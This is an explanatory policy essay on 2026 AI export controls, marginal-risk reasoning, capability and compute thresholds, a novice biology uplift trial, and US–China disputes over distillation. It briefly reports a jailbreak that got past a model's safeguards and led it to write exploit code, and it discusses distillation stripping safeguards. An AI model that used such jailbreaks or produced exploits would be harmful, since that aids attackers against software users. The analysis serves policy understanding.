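Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company said that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable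 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

#### The reasons

Officials gave more than one reason. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter didn't say how those services would use them. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

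These reasons support different restrictions. A fear of Chinese and Russian intelligence services doesn't obviously justify cutting off a Canadian hospital's access to the models. The need to strengthen government systems resembles the reasoning behind Helen Toner's adaptation buffer, and it could justify a short suspension for everybody, since an American criminal could also misuse the models. Neither reason makes foreign nationality in general a good test of who is dangerous.

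The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with compute. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

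Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight other models the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. The finding also concerns only one jailbreak, so it doesn't show what an attacker might do with a better one.

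#### The legal basis

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the Bureau inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

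Such a notice is called an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect without the usual public rulemaking. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had fairly regularly sent such letters to US exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to restrict sales to particular customers in China. The June letter was unusual because it covered nearly every foreigner in the world.

The letter used each of the terms defined above. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending a model out of the United States or between foreign countries, passing it on within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. If "the model" means the weights, ordinary users did none of these things, because the weights stayed on the provider's servers. The order could then apply only to people who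 could obtain the weights, such as some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order therefore affected ordinary users only if access itself was a release. The Harvard essay argues that it wasn't, because a user who sends a prompt gets an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the design. The essay also compares using a model with sharing object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of learning from a model's answers should make access one.

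Another objection was that section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order was worldwide. To meet the definition of technology, the models also had to be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter didn't identify one. Four members of the House asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the statute's process of public notice and consultation between agencies, and whether other models had the same abilities.

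Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if a jailbreak might give foreigners access to cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. An official may need to act before knowing how serious a jailbreak is, but the wording of the law must still cover the act being stopped.

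#### How it ended

A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for selected organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that they could have it without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that over 100 companies and agencies were included. For these users, the government now based access on employer rather than nationality.

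Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. But Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

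### Does access transfer a capability or only a service?

If the government's lawyers and Anthropic's couldn't use the words "transfer", "export" or "release", they could agree that the user received answers, that the weights stayed where they were, and that Anthropic could cut the user off. They might still disagree about what the user can do while they have access and what the user can still do after it ends.

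On one view, access is only a service, which gives users the results of a capability but not the capability itself. The best argument for this view is that the provider keeps control. It can see requests, refuse some of them and end the arrangement. When Fable 5's filters block a request, for example, they send it to a weaker model. The suspension is also good evidence for this view. Hundreds of millions of people lost the use of Fable 5 within hours of one letter, and no developer could have done that with weights that people had already downloaded.

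The best argument on the other side is that the harm can occur even if the weights never leave the provider's servers. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency gets around a model's safeguards for one afternoon and obtains working attacks on 20 software flaws that nobody else knows about. If the provider closes the account the next morning, the agency still has the attacks and can use them to break into the computers it was targeting until someone repairs the flaws.

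The 20 flaws remain dangerous even though, as defenders of the service view can point out, the agency can't find a twenty-first. This suggests that we should treat access and answers separately. Access is a service that the provider can withdraw, but the user can keep, copy and pass on an answer that contains a working attack.

Rozenshtein describes a legal version of this position, in which certain outputs count as technology because they are information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. The word "release" would then apply in its ordinary sense, since the provider plainly gives each answer to the user. The Harvard essay objects that this can't justify the June letter, which named the models but no particular outputs. It adds that an output doesn't exist until someone asks for it, so a ban on access in advance would again target something merely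 potential.

The definition of transfer affects which policy seems natural. If access is a transfer, the government can require a licence for each foreign user, and the provider has to check users' nationalities. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies might also have to check which employees use the model indirectly through other software. If only some outputs are transfers, the provider has to recognise and block those outputs, whoever asks for them. This is much closer to what Anthropic's filters are already designed to do, although they block some harmless requests and may miss some dangerous ones.

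Access to a model can be regulated even if it is classed as a service. US sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services", as the Harvard essay notes, under a different statute from the one that governs exports. Congress could likewise restrict who may use a dangerous model without treating that use as a transfer of the model. The distinction between access and answers is hardest to maintain when a user collects enough answers to train another model, because that user may keep part of the original model's general ability as well as the answers.

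## What makes a transfer dangerous

Most transfers of AI are harmless, so a government that has defined "transfer" must still decide which few to stop. People use four criteria, often without saying which. They may consider a transfer dangerous because the model has passed a capability threshold, meaning that it can do some listed harmful thing, because the transfer adds risk beyond that of existing alternatives, because the recipient is hostile or careless, or because the model took more than a set amount of compute to train.

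The table applies each criterion on its own to four hypothetical transfers.

| Transfer | Capability | Added risk | Recipient | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives a secure government laboratory the weights of a model that could help make a pathogen (2 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Dangerous | Safe | Safe | Dangerous |
| A university publishes a protein model that can design toxins and has no equal (5 × 10²² FLOP) | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous, since anyone may download it | Safe |
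| A firm sells a hostile intelligence service a hacking model no better than a free one (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Dangerous | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| A film company publishes a video model that has no dangerous abilities (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Safe | Safe | Dangerous, since anyone may download it | Dangerous |

The criteria conflict because they apply at different points in one causal chain. Training compute contributes to capability. Capability and the recipient's intentions affect the probability of harm, and added risk is the difference between that probability and what it would have been without the transfer. The earlier links are easier to measure but are weaker evidence of harm. A developer can count training operations before anyone has tested the model, but nobody can measure added risk directly, because that would require observing what would have happened if the transfer hadn't taken place.

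### Marginal risk

Added risk is usually called marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For a single transfer, we can write it as

marginal risk = S × (p₁ − p₀).

The absolute risk of a transfer is S × p₁, where S is the severity of the harm and p₁ is its probability over a stated period if the transfer goes ahead. The marginal risk is S × (p₁ − p₀), where p₀ is the probability over the same period if the transfer doesn't go ahead. If a transfer raises the probability of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the absolute risk is 110 expected deaths and the marginal risk is 10. The marginal risk formula applies only if the transfer doesn't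 also make the attack deadlier. If it does, each probability has to be multiplied by its own severity.

A very severe harm can dominate the result even if it is very unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of killing that many people counts as much in the formula as adding an 8 per cent chance of killing 10,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, so for the worst harms the formula mostly shows which guesses matter.

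Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis into six steps, listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk and the defences that exist without open models, gathers evidence of the marginal (added) risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies didn't clearly assess marginal risk. This finding reflects the quality of the evidence in early 2024 and doesn't mean that the risk was low. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the marginal risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

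### An equivalent model in four months

Suppose a developer's new model passes a capability threshold, and a rival will publish the weights of an equivalent model in four months, about the average lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models. The developer wants to know whether it can publish its own weights now. Assume that an attack would kill 10,000 people, and that its probability is 0.01 per cent a month while no such model is public and 0.05 per cent a month afterwards. We can add monthly probabilities this small.

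| Period counted | Probability if it publishes now | Probability if it doesn't | Added expected deaths | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 0.05% | 0.01% | 4 | 5 |
| First four months | 0.20% | 0.04% | 16 | 5 |
| First year | 0.60% | 0.44% | 16 | 1.4 |
| First five years | 3.00% | 2.84% | 16 | 1.06 |
| The year after the rival publishes | 0.60% | 0.60% | 0 | 1 |

A regulator who blocks any release that doubles the probability of an attack would block this one if she measured the risk over four months, but not if she measured it over a year. A regulator who blocks releases that add at least 10 expected deaths would block it if he measured over four months or more, but not over one month. An official who looks only at the year after the rival publishes would find no marginal risk.

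The most defensible measure is the difference in expected deaths, counted at least until the alternative arrives. The ratio falls over longer periods only because the rival's model causes a growing share of the total, while the 16 expected deaths from publishing early remain. The developer can then ask whether four extra months of public benefit are worth that risk. If the rival took a year instead of four months, publishing early would add 48 expected deaths.

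The example also takes the rival's decision as given, so it leaves out what the two developers could achieve by agreement. If both have the model ready and each expects the other to publish in four months, each will calculate that publishing now adds 16 expected deaths in the first year. But if both held back for the year, they would prevent 48 expected deaths.

### Which alternatives count

The value of p₀ depends on what the analyst assumes people already have. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen separate a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used.

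With a post-AI baseline, each release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises the probability of an attack by no more than 10 per cent over the best available model. After 20 such releases, the probability could be 6.7 times the original, even if every developer obeyed the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as especially bad policy for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not one that people have already downloaded.

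A pre-AI baseline, by contrast, can keep a model classified as dangerous long after its abilities have become common, when restricting one more copy achieves almost nothing. A government probably needs both baselines. The post-AI baseline helps it decide whether stopping a particular transfer would do any good, and the pre-AI baseline helps it judge whether the total risk has become intolerable, in which case it would have to restrict all developers together.

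Some companies compare themselves with competitors when they choose their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to such comparisons. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

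Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could apply this reliably. It may overestimate a rival's model or miss safeguards that the rival keeps secret. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

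A forum post, *Marginal Risk is BS*, makes a similar comparison with two laboratories, each so insecure that it has a 1 per cent chance every month of starting a pandemic. Neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other. But they would have no excuse under the formula either, since the second laboratory roughly doubles the probability of a pandemic. Misuse can be different, because an attacker who has downloaded one model may gain nothing from another just like it. The post's moral objection still has some force in that case, since we would blame a shopkeeper who sold a knife to a man he knew was planning a murder, even if the shop next door sold knives too.

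### The recipient

The shopkeeper is at fault because he knows who the customer is. A supplier that picks its customers can also check who they are, but a developer that publishes its weights can't. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four tiers of people who might use a published model: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An open release reaches all four at once. A professional team can also help ordinary users by removing a model's safeguards and republishing it for them to run.

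Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge open weights by what the best-equipped attacker could do with them, and to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also consider the setting in which people will use the model and how well society could withstand an attack, so whether a model is acceptable to publish might change from year to year as defences improve or weaken. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights, so Z.AI was proposing stricter treatment for its own products.

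Careless recipients are harder to identify than hostile ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. If a hospital trained a model on its own records, the model could start answering questions it used to refuse. A hostile state might also steal weights from a laboratory that received them legitimately but has poor security.

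Staged release lets a developer start with recipients it trusts. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. This gives defenders some time, but anyone can still get the model at the last stage.

### How developers draw the line

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

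| Level | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, for biology and chemistry | Someone with a basic technical background | Create a known threat |
| OpenAI's Critical, for biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Create a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human help |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Make a known weapon |
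| Anthropic's CB-2 | A team that lacks rare expert talent | Develop a new weapon |

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It rates a model Critical if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards even during development, and promises to halt development until it has specified them.

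OpenAI's High level for biology includes some of the other criteria. The help must be meaningful compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, a fixed pre-AI baseline, and the recipient must be a novice. The severity criterion comes from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A threshold is therefore often a judgement about marginal risk made in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, likewise describes such frameworks as most useful where a model is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools.

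But the thresholds don't specify how much risk is tolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that established risk management usually starts from an explicit method for deciding this, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. Two companies could agree that a model had reached the High threshold and still disagree about whether 16 expected deaths were too many.

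Developers may also have to act before they know whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold.

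In its *System Card* (2026), published on 9 June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it hadn't reached CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

The two statements can both be true. In September, Anthropic described CB-2 as functionally replacing rare expert talent, and a tool can save a capable team months of work without supplying the expert it lacks. However, *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of an earlier Anthropic assessment, defines CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" such teams produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic had already conceded that much of this definition was met, so the verdict depended on whether the help extended to weapons that destructive.

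For marginal risk, the admission about well-resourced actors matters more than the CB-2 classification. If the help raises a state weapons programme's chance of success, p₁ rises whether or not the model counts as CB-2. Anthropic also let only trusted partners use Mythos 5, which provided some protection that the threshold didn't, but that protection lasts only as long as nobody steals the weights.

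Anthropic reached the same verdict, CB-1 but not CB-2, for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how much the September verdict depended on evaluations run with people. Such evaluations can capture more than automated tests, but they are slower and harder for outsiders to repeat.

### A trial with 153 novices

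Researchers can directly test whether AI helps novices, which is the question behind High and CB-1. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with leading AI models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on five laboratory tasks that stand in for skills needed to make a virus.

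Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. In a post-hoc analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The main test, which the researchers had specified in advance, showed no benefit from AI, and even the top of the interval is well short of a tenfold increase. These findings support the view that the danger is exaggerated. The evidence for concern includes the estimate of 1.4 and the 85.5 per cent probability, from the statistical model, that AI was of some help. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

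The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimated ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI, that interval implies a success rate with AI of between 4.6 and 15.5 per cent, and a government could reasonably treat those two rates very differently.

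The chance of finishing these tasks is also different from the probability of harm in the formula. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would need to obtain. But AI might encourage more people to try, and a trial that assigns people to attempt the tasks can't measure that.

The results provide little evidence about later models. The models in the trial were about a year older than Mythos 5, and people may have become better at using AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". Because they recruited novices, the trial has no direct bearing on CB-2 or on how much a model could help an expert. It compared AI with no AI, so it can't show how much one more model adds to those already available.

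### Training compute as a proxy

A trial like this takes months to run and report, and by then developers may have released stronger models. Training compute appeals to legislators partly because the developer knows it as soon as training ends and can usually estimate it before it starts. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe the main thresholds in Aspen Digital's 2026 guide to legal definitions of AI. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model.

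The US threshold is usually ten times higher than the European one. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to proposed reporting rules for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations. The developer in the first section, with its 10,000 chips, would pass the European threshold after about 29 days of training and the US threshold after about 289.

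The case for using compute as a proxy for dangerous capability is that larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and only wealthy firms can afford them. A compute threshold therefore spares small developers, and firms can't easily dispute whether they have crossed it. Capability tests lack both advantages. They also come later, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation might not test thoroughly.

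The main objection, which also applied to the control on model weights, is that new models below the threshold catch up with older ones above it as algorithms improve. A single threshold therefore cannot keep tracking the same dangerous ability while covering only the leading firms. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to track that ability, but each cut would bring in more and smaller developers. Raising it to cover only the leading firms would miss abilities that were dangerous when they first appeared and still are.

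Lenhart and colleagues mention other gaps in compute thresholds. Developers may aim to stay just below a threshold. California's threshold counts compute used for later fine-tuning, but it's unclear whether it would count the growing amount that models use to reason before they answer. The threshold could also miss narrow models with foreseeable dangers and small models distilled from large ones.

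These problems are less serious if compute decides only who must be tested. The Biden order worked roughly this way, using compute to decide who had to report but defining the models of concern by their ability to perform dangerous tasks, even if the developer had added safeguards. The Commission's guidelines also treat 10²³ FLOP as a presumptive sign that a model is general-purpose, but they exclude a model that only transcribes speech, however much compute it took. Exceptions like this make the rule more accurate but give developers grounds to dispute whether it applies to them.

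The US government dropped the 10²⁶ threshold twice, first when it revoked the Biden order in January 2025 and again when it repealed the control on model weights in November 2026. California's law directs a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. At the pace Pilz and colleagues reported for image recognition, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 60 per cent from one review to the next.

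## Distillation: when learning from a model's outputs counts as a transfer

In distillation, someone collects millions of answers from a model and trains another model on them. They may then no longer need the first model, whereas someone who got a single working attack from it would have only that answer. In 2026, US officials accused Chinese companies of using distillation to take American technology, and China's government replied that the companies were using an ordinary technique. The two governments describe the technique in almost the same way, and much of their dispute is therefore about the adjectives US officials add to it.

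### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then picking one. To distil a model, a developer collects prompts and the answers of a "teacher" model. The developer then adjusts the weights of a "student" model so that it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the adjustments try to reduce

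loss = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_T).

Here q₁ is the probability the student assigns to the first token of the teacher's answer, q₂ is the probability it assigns to the second token given the first, and so on. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the token adds about 0.7.

An older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90 per cent of the time, Sydney 8 per cent and Melbourne 2 per cent. A developer with access to these probabilities can teach the student all three at once. A customer who sees only the text would need 50 answers on average to see Melbourne once. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* makes this distinction and classes the Chinese laboratories' alleged use of Claude,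 Anthropic's model, as distillation from text alone.

A student model can learn more from an answer that includes the teacher model's reasoning steps. For example, if the teacher answers "What is 17 × 24?" with only "408", the student gets one number to imitate, but if the teacher first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, the student also gets a method that works for other numbers. Anthropic withholds Claude's raw reasoning from customers partly to make distillation harder.

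The teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes requests from the Chinese company DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades to reward a student for its own best attempts, in which case the student may never see an answer written by the teacher.

Distillation can transfer part of a capability using only many of the teacher's answers, while the teacher's weights and code stay on the provider's servers. The student has different weights and may have a different design, and its developer still needs chips, engineers and a reasonably capable model to start from. But the student keeps what it has learned after the provider closes the developer's account.

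The student may also gain abilities beyond what the answers cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers contained little about those subjects. The company attributes this to general reasoning carrying over. Safeguards are less likely to carry over, because training data such as answers to coding questions contains few refusals.

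### The rival definitions

Anthropic's two publications are among the main sources for the US case. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). U.S. House bill 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would punish a "model extraction attack". China's Commerce Ministry answered the agencies on 9 September, and Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* gives a long English account of the reply.

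| Who defines it | Distillation they accept | Distillation they condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs | "Illicit" use by competitors to acquire another laboratory's capabilities |
| Anthropic, September | Training a smaller student to mimic a larger teacher | An "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract and replicate capabilities "without authorization" |
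| NSA, CISA and FBI | A "legitimate and useful technique" | "Aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation at industrial scale |
| House bill, as introduced | Training that the owner's terms or permission allow | "Unauthorized extracting" of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model |
| China's Commerce Ministry | A common and neutral technique by which models learn from one another | None |

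Without the words "illicit", "malicious", "industrial-scale" and "unauthorized", the first four rows would contain almost no criticism of anything the ministry defends. The accusation depends on those words, and some are easier to check than others.

"Illicit" means that the act breaks a rule, without specifying which one. "Malicious" describes the motive. A company that wants a cheaper coding assistant has a commercial motive, so calling it malicious adds little unless it also plans to harm someone.

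The term "industrial-scale" has no defined threshold. In February Anthropic applied it to three campaigns, the smallest of which, DeepSeek's, involved just over 150,000 exchanges. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over about three months, roughly a thousand times as many. Anthropic also reported that its researchers got large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so a small campaign might transfer substantial capability.

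"Unauthorized" has the clearest test, because one can read the owner's terms. But the owner writes those terms, so if it adds a ban on training to its contract, previously legitimate distillation becomes unauthorized even though the student model learns the same things. For this reason, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports legislation on the subject, objects that the House bill relies too heavily on terms of service.

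The bill as introduced in April is open to this objection. It treats unauthorized extraction as an attack if the querying does any of these: gets around an access control, uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid using outputs to train another model. A customer who used a real account and only broke such a term would therefore have carried out an attack. The House committee amended the bill before the Center published its criticism, so the Center may have been objecting to different wording.

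Other sources include wrongdoing in the definition of distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) describes it as something a company does "using false accounts". On that definition, a company that shrinks its own model for use on phones isn't distilling it. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, told a local radio station that "it's called model extraction, or distillation" and described it as a new frontier of Chinese theft, according to WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*. Under either usage, the Chinese ministry's defence of distillation would seem absurd, since it would amount to defending fraud or theft.

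### What the wrong is supposed to be

The accusers allege several wrongs at once.

| | Breach of contract | Theft | Evasion of export policy | Danger to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, of its terms and regional limits | Yes, including stolen cards and access keys | Yes | Yes, through lost safeguards |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Yes | Suggested by "proprietary" and "extraction" | Less prominent than the companies' own regional limits | Less prominent than the threat to US technological leadership |
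| House bill | Yes, and breaking a ban on training is enough by itself | Yes, in its title | Yes, through its export penalties | Yes, as a threat to national security |
| China's Commerce Ministry | The terms are unfair | No | No, the US is protecting a monopoly | No, distillation spreads the benefits |

These wrongs can occur separately, as two invented cases show. Suppose Anthropic sold DeepSeek the right to train on ten million of Claude's answers. DeepSeek would breach no contract and steal nothing, but any danger to the public would be the same as if it had trained on them without permission, and so would the help to China, whose access to chips the United States restricts. Now suppose a Canadian student opens an account under a false name and trains a homework helper on a thousand answers, against the provider's terms. She has broken a contract and perhaps committed a minor fraud, but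 she hasn't evaded any chip control or endangered anyone.

The charge of theft needs the most care because the owner still has the model afterwards, though it may lose sales and the advantage of being the only one able to offer some ability. Anthropic says the resellers behind many of these accounts use stolen credit cards and access keys. Stealing those is theft in the ordinary sense, but the victims include the cardholders and the companies whose keys were taken. The bill's opening statement lists weights and architectures among the things that extraction attacks acquire, and WIRX describes the bill as aimed at stopping people from copying them. Distillation copies neither, whereas breaking into a server and taking the weights would be much closer to burglary.

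Supporters of the bill stress export policy. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorses it, saying it would close a "loophole" that lets China get around chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Anthropic makes a similar argument but adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Both can be true, since a strong model's answers may replace some but not all of the computation a developer would otherwise need. If they replace most of it, denying China chips will achieve little as long as Claude is sold anywhere.

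The danger to the public depends on the student model, not on how its developer got the answers used to train it. A laboratory can add its own safeguards after distillation, and a model trained from scratch can lack them. Distillation adds risk when the student is more capable than the model the laboratory would have built anyway, or arrives earlier. A rule aimed at this danger would require testing the finished model, whoever trained it.

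### Testing the definitions

Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca in March 2023 by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. That is about a third as many as the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research partly for that reason. The researchers published their method and data, so the project wasn't covert. Under the House bill as introduced, it would still count as an attack if it broke OpenAI's ban, which could depend on whether a research model competes with OpenAI. Stanford wouldn't be penalized either way, because the bill's penalties target foreign persons and companies.

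Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, is a harder case for the term "industrial-scale". Microsoft trained it on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, many with step-by-step explanations. That is well above the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Moonshot AI in February, and the aim of transferring reasoning was similar. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and published what it had done. If its agreement with OpenAI allowed the training, every American definition would treat Orca as legitimate. Permission and openness, rather than scale or mechanism, would then distinguish Orca from the Moonshot case.

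China's Commerce Ministry makes the reverse claim, that research reports by US companies disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. The statement, as Global Times reports it, doesn't name the companies. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models, but a company can do that by altering the published weights, without training on the model's answers. If a US laboratory did train a student model on answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, the House bill wouldn't apply, because Kimi isn't closed, its owner isn't American and the laboratory isn't foreign. The last two reasons are about nationality, which supports the ministry's complaint of a double standard. The first is about permission. If Kimi's licence allowed the training, the laboratory would have the consent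 that Anthropic refuses to give.

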